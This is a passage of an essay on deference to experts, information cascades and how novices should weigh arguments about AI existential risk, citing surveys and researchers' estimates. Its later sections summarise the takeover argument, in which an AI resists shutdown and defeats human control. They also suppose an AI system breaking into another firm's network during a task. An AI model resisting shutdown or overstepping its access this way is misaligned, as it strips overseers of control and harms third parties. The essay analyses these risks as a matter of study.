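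In many of these studies the professionals had information that the formula didn't use, but it didn't usually help them. They did relatively worse when they had interviewed the patient. Yet by Constantin and Grundmann's argument, the professionals had no special reason to set their own judgement aside, because the formula didn't use all their evidence.

Professionals can do worse than a formula even when they can see its answer and overrule it. Grove and colleagues' comparison of professionals with formulas doesn't show this, but a study by Leli and Filskov does. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl, 1989) describes the study, in which clinicians used intelligence test results to identify progressive brain damage. A statistical rule classified 83% of new cases correctly. Without the rule, inexperienced clinicians classified 63% correctly and experienced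 ones 58%. When they could see the rule's answers, the two groups improved to 68% and 75%, still below the 83% they would have reached by copying the rule.

The clinicians benefited from a better source but lost part of the benefit by overruling it too often, which is the pattern Huemer feared. One study of a single diagnosis can't settle how people in general treat experts, and clinicians may have professional pride at stake that laypeople lack.

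Meehl described a case in which it is right to overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but someone knows that he has just broken his leg. That person should ignore the prediction, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs. Dawes, Faust and Meehl accept such exceptions but argue that clinicians see them far more often than they occur. Lackey's proposal to make an exception whenever one feels certain would also lead to too many exceptions.

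Unlike a formula, a human expert can reconsider his answer when someone mentions a fact he left out. So a layperson who thinks she knows something important that the expert has missed can tell him and ask whether it changes his mind, instead of ignoring it or overruling him. If he explains that he had already allowed for it, she has little reason to depart from his verdict. If he hadn't thought of it, his new verdict will take it into account, and he will probably weigh it more accurately than she would.

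## What is lost when most people refuse or defer

Someone who adopts an expert's answer will usually be right more often, but her opinion gives no new evidence to anyone who later counts it. This does little harm if she is the only one who defers, but if most people do, a huge agreement can rest on a handful of judgements, just as agreement among five experts rests on one judgement if four copied the fifth.

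### How a crowd settles on the wrong answer

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that this can happen even when everyone reasons well. In their model, people choose one after another, and each sees what the earlier people chose but not why. Suppose they have to say whether a new remedy works, and the chance that it does is 50%. Each person also has private evidence, called a signal, that points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of everyone else's. When the evidence is evenly balanced, people follow their own signals.

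The first person has only her signal, so she follows it. The second follows his own too, because it either agrees with her choice or balances it, so the first two choices reveal both signals. If both people said that the remedy works, the third should say so too, even if her signal points the other way, because she has two signals against one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was, as is everyone after him. This is called an information cascade. If the first two people disagree, their choices cancel out, and the third and fourth are in the same position as the first two were.

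The first two people are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. In the other 42% of cases the process restarts, so the chance of ending up in a wrong cascade is:

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.155

(Bikhchandani and colleagues have people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. Choices then reveal less, and the chance rises to about 25%.)

Each person in the queue acts reasonably, because someone who joins the cascade is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% if she relied on her own signal. But if 101 people had written down their signals before seeing anyone's choice, the majority would have been wrong on fewer than two questions in 100,000. In the queue, the signals of three or four people typically determine the outcome, even if a million others follow.

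Putting the best-informed person first can make this worse. Suppose he is right 71% of the time and everyone else is right 70% of the time. The second person and everyone after her should follow him regardless of their own signals, so the whole queue is right 71% of the time. If he were right only 69% of the time, the second person would trust her own signal, and the queue would settle on the right answer about 80% of the time.

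As Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, a group may do better if the first several people choose without seeing one another's choices. If 21 people did this and everyone else followed their majority, the followers would be right more than 97% of the time. But each of the 21 would be right only 70% of the time and would have done better to wait and copy someone, even though deferring is bad for the group.

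A little new evidence can correct a cascade, because it only has to outweigh the few signals that started it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasionally publishing a signal for everyone to see. When signals are right 75% of the time, a queue of 1,000 people ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time if no signals are published, and 98% of the time if an average of ten are. So most people can safely defer as long as a few investigate for themselves and publish what they find.

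Scientists publish their reasons as well as their conclusions, so they should be less prone to cascades than the people in the model. A layperson who defers does no harm as long as nobody counts her as an independent judge. The danger is greater among specialists, so Dellsén wants people to stop deferring once others consult them as experts.

People who refuse don't join a cascade, but if they all learned their priors from the same schoolbooks, they don't supply independent judgements either. They also reject true arguments as firmly as false ones, a drawback Alexander accepted when he called the policy a "social safety valve". A correct new argument can then persuade only people competent to judge it, and everyone else will keep the old view until they are willing to defer to those people.

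### Keeping an unpopular idea alive

Even people who share all their evidence can abandon a true idea too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009). In his model, scientists test whichever method looks better to them and learn from their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. If they all hear about a run of bad luck with the better method, they may all drop it, and then nobody produces the results that would show it was better.

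A simpler example with invented figures shows the effect. An old treatment cures 50% of patients, and a new one cures 55%. Ten laboratories each try the new treatment on 20 patients. If they pool their results and abandon it when fewer than half of the 200 patients recover, there is about a 7% chance that they will all abandon the better treatment. If each laboratory applies the same rule to its own patients only, a quarter of the laboratories will abandon it on average, but the chance that all ten do is about one in a million. The laboratories that carry on can later persuade the others. Until then, patients at the other laboratories get the worse treatment, and this happens more often than it would if the results were pooled.

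Something like this seems to have happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large American study failed to find bacteria living in the human stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s, and it turned out to be right about most ulcers.

Zollman found that stubbornness can have the same benefit as poor communication, because scientists who begin with extreme beliefs keep testing a method after disappointing results. But a community that has both extreme beliefs and limited information may never agree. The benefit supports stubbornness in researchers, but not in novices who refuse to accept arguments they can't refute, because those novices don't run tests.

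Scientists should not necessarily communicate less. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that the benefit of limited communication disappears under many other assumptions about community size and problem difficulty. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*, add that whatever keeps rival theories alive can also delay agreement on the right one. The safer lesson is that some people should keep working on ideas that most of their colleagues reject.

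### Continental drift

Geology nearly lost a true idea this way. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since drifted apart. He pointed out that the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and that rock formations and fossils match across the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the theory for about half a century. An outsider who deferred to them would have rejected it too, and changed her mind only when they did.

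| Period | State of the debate | What deference advised |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s | Matching coasts and fossils, but no force strong enough to move continents | Disbelieve, with some doubt |
| 1930s and 1940s | Arthur Holmes suggests currents in the Earth's mantle; few geologists change their minds | Disbelieve, with some doubt |
| 1950s | Magnetism in old rocks suggests that continents have moved | Become much less sure |
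| 1960s | Magnetic patterns on the sea floor show it spreading | Move from doubt to belief |
| 1970s | Drift is part of standard geology | Believe |

If she had grown up believing that continents stay put and refused to be persuaded by arguments she couldn't assess, no such argument for drift would have changed her mind at any point, even in the 1970s. She could have caught up only by accepting the word of experts, which strict refusal still allows.

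Her disbelief in the 1920s was reasonable. To a reader who knew no geology, Wegener would have looked much as Velikovsky did later. He came from another field and had a sweeping theory that explained many puzzles at once, and the specialists mostly opposed him. They also had a good objection. Wegener suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides moved the continents, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that such forces were far too weak.

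It would have been unreasonable, however, to be certain that continental drift was false. Geologists had accepted the ice ages without agreeing on a cause, so the lack of a known force didn't show that continents had never moved. Drift also had able supporters, including the South African geologist Alexander du Toit. Someone who gave it a 5 or 10% chance would have respected the majority's view while staying open to later evidence.

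By the 1950s the outsider would have had a harder choice, because much of the new evidence came from physicists who studied magnetism, while many field geologists were still unconvinced. If she had counted only geologists as experts, she would have changed her mind several years later than if she had included the physicists.

The delay would have done her almost no harm, since little in her life depended on whether Africa had moved. Thirty years of mistaken consensus mattered a great deal to someone with an ulcer. Neither example shows that believing mavericks is a good policy. We remember Wegener and Marshall because they were right, and someone who believed every maverick with a striking case would also have believed Velikovsky, who was wrong.

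### The dispute over modesty

The biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis (2017) argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that a person should give her own conviction no more weight than that of anyone else equally well placed to judge, and should follow the experts wherever there are any.

His main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their evidence about a particular tree. Adam is 80% sure it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver, an onlooker, knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equally reliable. Oliver should say 60%, and over thousands of such trees he would do better than if he always sided with the same person. Adam should say 60% too, because he knows that Beatrice is as reliable as he is, and his opinion isn't more accurate just because it is his own.

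Lewis admits that averaging isn't always right. In a case he takes from the software developer Hal Finney, two people each see one of two tossed coins, and each sees heads. Each gives a probability of 1/2 that both coins are heads. Once they hear each other's answers, they should both be certain, because anyone who had seen tails would have said zero. Averaging works better for Adam and Beatrice because neither has evidence that the other lacks.

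Many people justify not deferring to experts by saying the experts are biased. Lewis would ask them, "How are you better?" Friedman overlooked that amateurs are biased too, and even an amateur who is less biased than the experts may know so much less that she does worse overall. Even if the professionals are hopeless, well-informed people outside the profession may still be more reliable than she is.

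The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacks this sort of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). In its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he proposes asking whether anyone could correct the experts' mistake and would gain by doing so. He won't second-guess the price of Microsoft shares, because thousands of well-paid traders get quick feedback and any of them can profit by trading on an error, which also corrects the price. But he was confident that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody else could change the policy, so a costly mistake could easily persist.

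The bank soon changed course, and Yudkowsky reports that the economy then grew by 2.3%. This is weak evidence that he was right, because one spell of growth could have had other causes. A reader also replied that Japan's earlier record wasn't so bad. Its output per working-age adult had grown by 1.4% a year from 1992 to 2007, compared with 2.0% in the United States, and its unemployment rate had never gone above 5.6%.

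Yudkowsky's test helps an outsider judge how much an expert consensus is worth. If the governors would have defended their policy whether or not it was working, their defence is almost no evidence that it was. But discounting their defence only returns her to her prior. By the same test, she should have been equally wary of ancient historians and of geologists in the 1920s, who had no quick way to find out whether they were right about the distant past. Yet Wegener, who challenged the geologists, was right, and Velikovsky, who challenged the historians, was wrong. To tell which challenger to believe, she has to be good at judging the rival views, and Lewis asks her to show that she is. In a review of *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Bayesian Investor makes a similar demand of anyone who claims to have spotted this kind of expert failure.

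Yudkowsky answers that recognising the right side in a dispute between experts is much easier than doing original work. He compares it to picking the likely winner of a fifty-kilometre race instead of running it. On monetary policy, he followed economists such as Scott Sumner rather than devising a policy of his own, partly because they had made accurate predictions. This is close to Goldman's advice about track records. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky concedes that many people who look for dissenting experts end up trusting faith healers. He also thinks a person should expect to improve on the world's knowledge at most about twice in a lifetime, after years of work.

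Alexander has been wrong himself. He once endorsed the obesity theories of Gary Taubes, whose *Good Calories, Bad Calories* he couldn't distinguish from the work of another Velikovsky. He also bet $25 at even odds that physicists wouldn't find the Higgs boson, because he had read attacks on string theory and thought modern physics might be unsound. He warns that someone who looks carelessly for bad incentives will find them in healthy fields as well as broken ones.

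Lewis says that, as far as he can see, even the people with the best reputations for being right against the consensus are wrong more often than not. He concedes that modest people will sometimes be slow to recognise a moral catastrophe such as slavery, but thinks mistaken enthusiasms are more common than true moral revolutions. He gives no count of either. Neither he nor Yudkowsky compares the records of modest and immodest people on a fair sample of questions. That comparison would do more than any anecdote to settle who is right.

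Yudkowsky and defenders of modesty needn't disagree about some of his examples, because people who are modest about what is true can still test unlikely ideas. His wife had severe winter depression that a standard lightbox hadn't helped, so he spent about $600 on 130 bright bulbs, and she seemed to get much better. Even if he had put the chance of success at 5%, the experiment would have been worth trying, because it was cheap and the possible benefit was large.

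### Stating two credences

Lewis's own advice can cause something like a cascade. Suppose Adam gives a claim 0.8, and Beatrice and Charlie would each give it 0.4 if they thought about it alone. Beatrice averages her view with Adam's and announces 0.6. Charlie then averages 0.8, 0.6 and his own 0.4, and also gets 0.6. This is higher than 0.53, the average of their three original opinions, because Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times, once directly and half through Beatrice's average.

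To prevent this, Lewis wants people to distinguish their credence "by my lights" from their credence "all things considered". Beatrice tells the others that her credence by her own lights is 0.4, but she acts on 0.6. In the queue, everyone could then act on the best available answer and still report their private signals, so later people's signals would no longer be lost. According to a comment on the forum copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, members of an online forum had been drawing a similar distinction between impressions and beliefs since 2008.

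Sumner, whom Yudkowsky trusted over the Bank of Japan, treats his own views this way. In a passage Lewis quotes, Sumner says he reaches his conclusions independently because that helps his profession find the truth. But if someone made him dictator, he thinks he should adopt the policy most economists favour, since he sees no objective reason to prefer his view to Paul Krugman's.

The distinction largely removes the double counting, and it lets a geologist in 1930 argue publicly for drift without risking anything on its being true. It works less well if people's impressions aren't their own. Someone who has known the consensus since she was a student can't easily work out what she would have thought without it. Bikhchandani and colleagues also observe that actions may be more credible evidence than statements of what people know. An expert may be careless about a number she doesn't intend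 to act on, and newspapers may report that number as her advice. The impression of a novice who can't tell good arguments from bad still gives other people no useful evidence.

The distinction also doesn't make anyone's working credence accurate any sooner. In 1930 the geologist's all-things-considered credence in continental drift would still have been low, because most of her colleagues rejected it.

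Someone also has to do the work of forming an impression. Years of study will hardly improve the decisions of a person who will act on the consensus anyway, so she has little reason to do that work for her own sake. Lewis accepts that if everyone left the work to others, nobody would discover anything. He also suspects that few people can spend a career on a theory they think is probably false, and that groundbreaking researchers may need to be overconfident. Universities and funders can help by paying people to investigate ideas that the funders consider unlikely. A geology department in 1930 that put the chance of continental drift at 5% could still have had good reason to employ someone to look for evidence of it.

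## Refusing to update on arguments about AI risk

Outsiders in 1930 could wait for geologists to settle the question of continental drift, because little in their lives depended on it. Outsiders today can't be as relaxed about the claim that AI could escape human control and destroy humanity. But to a novice this claim looks a lot like Wegener's or Velikovsky's, because it is sweeping and strange, and clever people defend it with reasoning that outsiders can't easily check.

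*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument in five steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do. King Midas had the same problem when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then couldn't eat his food. Whatever its goal, a system will probably seek things that help achieve it, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A system that can improve its own abilities might quickly become far more intelligent than people. When people notice that it isn't doing what they meant and try to shut it down or change its goals, it will probably resist. By then it could foresee and defeat their attempts to regain control, and its goals might be incompatible with human survival.

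### How much the field resembles Velikovsky's

A mistake in this argument would be hard to catch for several reasons. The conclusion depends on most of the steps, so an error in one can be enough to undermine it. Words like "goal" and "intelligence" are loose enough that their meaning can shift from one step to the next. And nobody can test the conclusion without building the system it describes.

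In January 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, made a case for discounting arguments about AI risk. He thinks the early arguments were about machines quite unlike today's, such as a program that calculates the best way to reach an explicit goal. Current systems instead learn from large amounts of data. Some of the old worries may still apply, but he isn't sure which. He accepts that an arbitrarily powerful system would be dangerous, but doubts that we can infer much from this about the next few decades, when the dangers may first appear in milder forms.

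His example of how loose concepts can spoil good reasoning comes from economics. The value of a building site doesn't depend on anything its owner does, so a tax on that value shouldn't distort the owner's decisions. Many people find this convincing. But someone has to measure what the land is worth, and the measurement can reintroduce the inefficiency.

A flaw like this weakens an argument without supporting the opposite conclusion. If "goal" poorly describes what goes on inside an AI system, a reader should be less sure that the system will seek power, but also less sure of any reassurance that relies on the same word. Sempere acknowledges that AI may turn out to be dangerous in a way nobody expected.

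The comparison with Velikovsky is imperfect. He contradicted an established account of the past, whereas no discipline has an established account of machines more capable than people. New evidence about AI also arrives every few months, while ancient historians rarely get new evidence that often.

Sempere's own estimates show that someone can discount an argument without dismissing it. He gave about a 40% chance that advanced AI systems that seek power would be possible and affordable to build by 2070, and about a 10% chance of "doom". He still calls the risk important and says the gap between his estimate and higher ones doesn't matter much in practice. He objects to near-certainty, such as the 96% chance of doom by 2070 given by someone he had recently met. He also thinks that 70 or 80% for a catastrophe within our lifetimes is probably just wrong.

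To arrive at a moderate figure, he separates the probability that a model gives from the probability that the model is right. Suppose a reader meets an argument that implies an 80% chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is one chance in ten that its concepts hold up, and if they don't, she would say 2%. Her overall credence is then:

0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.098

So she can distrust the argument heavily and still end up near 10%, though the inputs here are invented. A strict refuser would ask where the one chance in ten came from, because if the reader can't judge the argument, that number is only another prior.

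Sempere also distrusts the settings in which people become worried about AI. He had taken part in a camp for young people that the Center for Applied Rationality helped to run until 2019. He thinks that taking people out of their normal lives makes them more receptive to strange ideas, "whether they are right or wrong". If so, the fact that someone was persuaded at such a camp is little evidence that the ideas are right (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). He also quotes a cofounder who had left the centre and said it had a hidden aim of luring participants into being scared about AI. That is one person's account, and a commenter who had attended two of the centre's workshops found neither of them dishonest.

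### Who stays in the debate

A small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and Sempere says no community has put the same effort into looking for arguments against. Members of Samotsvety, his forecasting group, compared this to Christian apologetics. There are many more full-time apologists than full-time opponents of apologetics, so even a fair-minded listener will find that the apologists have an answer to every objection. Someone who thinks the case for AI risk is absurd will probably work on something else and never write the best objection she might have developed over several years.

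*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* quotes the economist Philip Trammell on a related problem. People who encounter an unusual claim hear a first round of arguments. How compelling these seem depends on their true strength plus some random error. People who aren't impressed leave, and the rest hear a second round, and so on. After a few rounds, most of those who have studied the claim in depth believe it, because those who weren't impressed have left.

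Suppose that an argument has five steps and each persuades 80% of the people who hear it. If 1,000 people start, this is what happens:

| Step | People who hear it | People who reject it and leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 102 |
| 5 | 410 | 82 |

About 328 people, or 33%, reach the end of the argument, and all of them believe it. The other two-thirds reject it at different points. Whenever a believer talks to a doubter, the doubter raises an objection that 80% of people would find mistaken. Sempere has heard committed believers say something similar, that every newcomer has their own reason for doubt and can be won over by addressing it.

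These numbers would be the same whether the conclusion was true or false, so a novice learns nothing from hearing that everyone who has worked through the whole argument accepts it. She would learn more from finding out who dropped out along the way. It counts against the argument if the people who know most about machine learning drop out more often than others, and in its favour if they tend to stay.

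The table assumes that everyone is equally easy to persuade. If half of the people instead accept each step 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time, the average is still 80%, but 44% reach the end, and 87% of those come from the first half. The final step also looks more persuasive than it is, because 90% of the people who reach it accept it, while only 80% of the whole group would. The first half may be more gullible or, if the argument is sound, may understand it better, and we can't tell which from this calculation.

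A reader of *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* objected that many critics had engaged with the arguments about AI, but badly, which lowered his opinion of those critics. The person who posted the piece agreed that poor objections are some evidence for the argument, but maintained that the selection effect still exists. Poor objections are probably weak evidence here, because if the most capable doubters leave early to do other work, the remaining critics will tend to be less impressive even if the doubters were right.

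Academic publishing shows a similar imbalance. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that systematically opposes the idea of existential risk from AI, although critics often attack it in the media. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher, supports the growth of AI safety as a field but thinks its classic arguments received too little scrutiny, even though millions of dollars and many people's careers depended on them.

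Critics often say that talk of extinction drives investment in AI and distracts people from the harm AI already does. When Swoboda and colleagues examined this and other popular objections, they found no evidence that such talk caused the investment, and thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Uuk, one of the co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about these risks. But the weakness of an objection in a newspaper is little evidence of what a determined critic could have produced in five years.

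### "It takes a bit of extra effort"

The longest replies under Sempere's post came from someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for many years. The writer was almost certainly Rob Bensinger, because Sempere addressed him as MIRI's "Research Communications" person, and MIRI's staff page *Rob Bensinger* describes that job.

Bensinger thought that Sempere was making too much of selection effects, because every widespread claim faces some selection unrelated to its truth. People probably say eleven-syllable sentences slightly more often than twelve-syllable ones, and this doesn't stop anyone from judging the longer sentences. He said that when people have argued about a question for decades, a reader can usually find the missing arguments with a few more minutes of searching. Unequal effort also matters less as a debate gets older.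 If one side does ten times as much work, this greatly affects who finds the tenth argument but has much less effect on who finds the thousandth.

He also argued that we should expect to see many arguments for danger if they are visibly correct and people share them for that reason, so their number isn't suspicious in itself. If a critic discounts MIRI because it mostly publishes reasons for worry, but would take a balanced list as proof that MIRI wasn't really worried, then MIRI cannot convince him. To discount the arguments fairly, the critic needs to explain why these people would have made them even if they were false.

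Bensinger thought the incentives had mostly favored being less worried about AI risk. MIRI began as an attempt to build advanced AI as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky concluded that it was dangerous only after some years. MIRI's first big donor, Peter Thiel, stopped supporting it within a few years because he found it too gloomy. Machine-learning researchers far outnumber people who work on AI risk, and they have a professional interest in their field being safe. Bensinger had also published a list of reasons to be less worried.

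Sempere answered that nobody has to be withholding counterarguments. Medieval theologians, for example, could sincerely produce many proofs of God. He would still respond to strong evidence, such as experiments or mathematical proofs, but much less to fuzzy arguments.

Bensinger is right that a count of arguments doesn't show bias, and his history of MIRI is some evidence against the simplest account of its motives, though he was on its staff. His remedy works for readers who can judge what they find, but it helps a novice less. If misleading arguments look flawless to her 85% of the time, more searching will give her more arguments that look flawless. She also can't find objections that were never written because potential critics didn't stay long enough to write them.

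A novice can still use the search to test herself, as Alexander did with rival theories of the Flood. She could read the best case she can find that AI will probably kill everyone, and then the best case that it almost certainly won't. If both convince her, at least one has misled her, and she has learned that her sense of being convinced is a poor guide to the truth on this subject.

### Which prior?

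Anyone who refuses to update on arguments that AI is dangerous should treat arguments that it is safe the same way. Companies that sell AI have money, talented writers and an interest in calming the public. They also influence which evidence gets published. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what their staff could publish from around 2022, as the companies began to sell products. One former OpenAI employee remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewing papers and blog posts. A novice who has noticed that worried people are more likely to join the debate should also consider that a communications team may have removed a worrying result before she could read it.

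If she sets aside the arguments on both sides, she keeps her prior. She had a prior about Egyptian chronology from her schoolbooks. But most people had no settled opinion about machines more intelligent than themselves until they encountered the arguments, so they have to construct a prior, usually by asking what the new case resembles and how often such cases have ended badly.

Laplace's rule of succession turns a record like that into a probability by adding one to the number of times something has happened, then dividing by the number of occasions plus two. If she counts 998 failed prophecies of the end of the world, the rule gives 1/1,000, or 0.1%. If she counts 98 major technologies instead, none of which destroyed humanity, it gives 1%. She could also count arrivals of a more capable species. The other human species died out when *Homo sapiens* spread across the world, which is one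 disaster on one occasion, so the rule gives 2/3.

The two right-hand columns below show her credence after she fails to find a flaw in an argument that AI is dangerous. One uses the novice's likelihood ratio from the chronology example, and the other uses the Egyptologist's.

| What advanced AI resembles | Prior | Novice (ratio 1.06) | Expert (ratio 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prophecy of doom | 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.8% |
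| A major technology | 1% | 1.1% | 15% |
| A more capable species | 67% | 68% | 97% |

A novice's conclusion about AI risk depends almost entirely on which comparison they use, and hardly at all on the argument itself. None of the three comparisons is very good. Prophecies of the end of the world were bound to have a perfect record of failure, because nobody would be around to record one that came true. Earlier technologies such as the steam engine never made plans, but an AI might. Nobody designed *Homo sapiens* to be useful to Neanderthals, whereas people design AI to be useful to them, and the Neanderthals' extinction may have had several causes.

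Sempere thought AI might change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and that people would adapt as they did to electricity. Bensinger saw no reason to use that comparison, because being able to do science isn't much like what a steam engine can do. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, rejects historical trends as a guide altogether. It argues that we can learn some things about an unprecedented future from computer science that we can't learn from history, including that fairly simple AI designs could plan their way to almost any outcome.

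All of these are arguments about AI, the kind the novice has just admitted she can't judge. But she can't choose a comparison without relying on one of them, at least implicitly, so she can't refuse such arguments entirely. Someone who says "people have always predicted the end of the world" and stops thinking has still accepted an argument, though a shorter one than the one they refused.

She could instead divide her confidence among the comparisons. If she gives the species comparison one chance in ten and splits the rest evenly between the other two, her prior comes to about 7%. Nearly all of that comes from the species comparison, even though she thinks it the least likely, and she would have to give it less than one chance in a hundred to get below 1%. Anyone can abuse this method by inventing another frightening comparison to raise her estimate. Still, it shows that she must be quite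 confident about what AI is like to justify a very low prior.

People may also pick a number for worse reasons. A commenter under Sempere's post noticed that many people settle on about 5%, and suspected they mean only that they can't rule it out. He asked why, in that case, they don't say 0.1% or 0.001%.

### Acting on a small chance

She may not need an exact figure to decide what to do, much as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average. If a safety research programme costing $10 billion cut the risk from 1% to 0.99%, it would save 800,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. Governments in rich countries often spend millions of dollars to prevent one death.

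She can consistently pay for the research and still refuse Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for her wallet and promises a vast reward. The mugger can always promise more to make up for her disbelief. The argument for the research relies on a 1% chance, which isn't tiny, and the stakes can't be raised in the same way because it counts only the 8 billion people alive now.

The reply doesn't work for every argument for precaution. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a trillion, but still favours precaution because of all the people who might ever live, is much closer to the mugger's victim. Whether a precaution would work matters as much as the size of the risk. A novice who can't judge whether AI is dangerous probably can't judge whether a particular research project would make it safer, and a project that has no effect is worth nothing however likely the danger is.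 Precautions can also do serious harm. Delaying AI systems that would have found new medicines could lead to deaths, so a ban needs a stronger justification than a research grant does.

A low credence in AI risk favours precautions that are cheap, reversible, or useful against other dangers. Sempere says his doubts make him more favourable to measures such as bunkers, which could protect people against a range of disasters, including unforeseen ones.

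### Arguments and observations

The case for refusal applies much less to reports of events than to arguments. Someone may exaggerate a report or leave out others, but can't make an event happen through clever wording alone. Sempere allowed for this, saying he could still change his mind by using the latest AI systems himself and by seeing which ideas best predicted their progress.

How much an observation should change a novice's mind depends on which part of the argument it bears on. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 demonstration by Urbina and colleagues that an AI system designed to find medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. A novice can take this result seriously without any theory of superintelligence. But it supports the worry that people will misuse AI, and has almost no bearing on whether AI could escape human control.

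Suppose instead that a company gives an AI system a task on its own computers, and the system breaks into another firm's network to get useful information. This would most directly support the claim that people struggle to get AI systems to do only what they intend, since the company plainly didn't want a break-in. It would also give some support to the claim that systems will seek other things as a means to their goals.

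The break-in would provide little evidence about the rest of the argument. It wouldn't show that an AI system can rapidly make itself far more intelligent than people, or that such a system would prevent people from shutting it down. If the company noticed and stopped the system within days, that would even be mildly reassuring, though how reassuring would depend on whether more capable systems would be as easy to stop.

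An incident like this should therefore raise a person's credence in catastrophe by less than the headlines might suggest. Suppose she thinks such an incident was 90% likely to happen by now if AI is heading for disaster, and 50% likely if it isn't, because carelessness could cause one either way. The likelihood ratio is 1.8. If she started at 1%, she should move to 1.8%, and if she started at Sempere's 10%, to about 17%. A system that its developers repeatedly tried and failed to shut down would be much stronger evidence, because hardly anyone who expects AI to stay under control would have predicted it.

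## Deferring to experts on AI risk

A novice who can't settle on a prior about AI could take one from experts. Under Huemer's rule, she should believe what the experts agree on and suspend judgement where they are divided. But experts can agree on one question about AI and disagree on another, so she should ask them separately whether the risk of catastrophe is more than negligible, how large it is, when it might arise, and what people should do about it.

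### Who counts as an expert

Several groups might count as Huemer's experts here. Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, but presumably most have never studied at length whether those systems could destroy humanity. Safety researchers have studied this question, but many people who found the danger implausible will have gone into other work, which is the selection effect Trammell described. Superforecasters, who are selected for unusually accurate forecasts, are good at turning scattered evidence into probabilities, but their records mostly concern politics and economics over short periods. None of these groups has a record of predicting catastrophes like this one, so the novice lacks the kind of evidence Goldman thought best.

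People who work at AI companies know things that outsiders don't, but their companies gain if customers think AI is powerful and may lose if governments think it is deadly. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and reports his claim that they admit their fear in private. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. A warning like his is better evidence than a reassurance because slowing down would probably cost his company money, though it might also help a leading company stay ahead.

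Safety researchers at AI companies give high estimates of the risk, but the estimates differ widely. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% and gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

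The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed Irving and eleven other current and former company employees for a video series. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, notes that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

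Novices could still defer to official panels. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is a government-backed assessment of the kind Anderson recommends to them. But Bengio has accused the AI industry of "playing Russian roulette with humanity". A novice should distinguish what a panel's members have agreed on from what its chair says elsewhere.

### What AI researchers say

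AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

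The main question was how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The median had been 5% a year earlier, but the risk the researchers saw probably didn't double, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose much less, from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for the 2023 survey.

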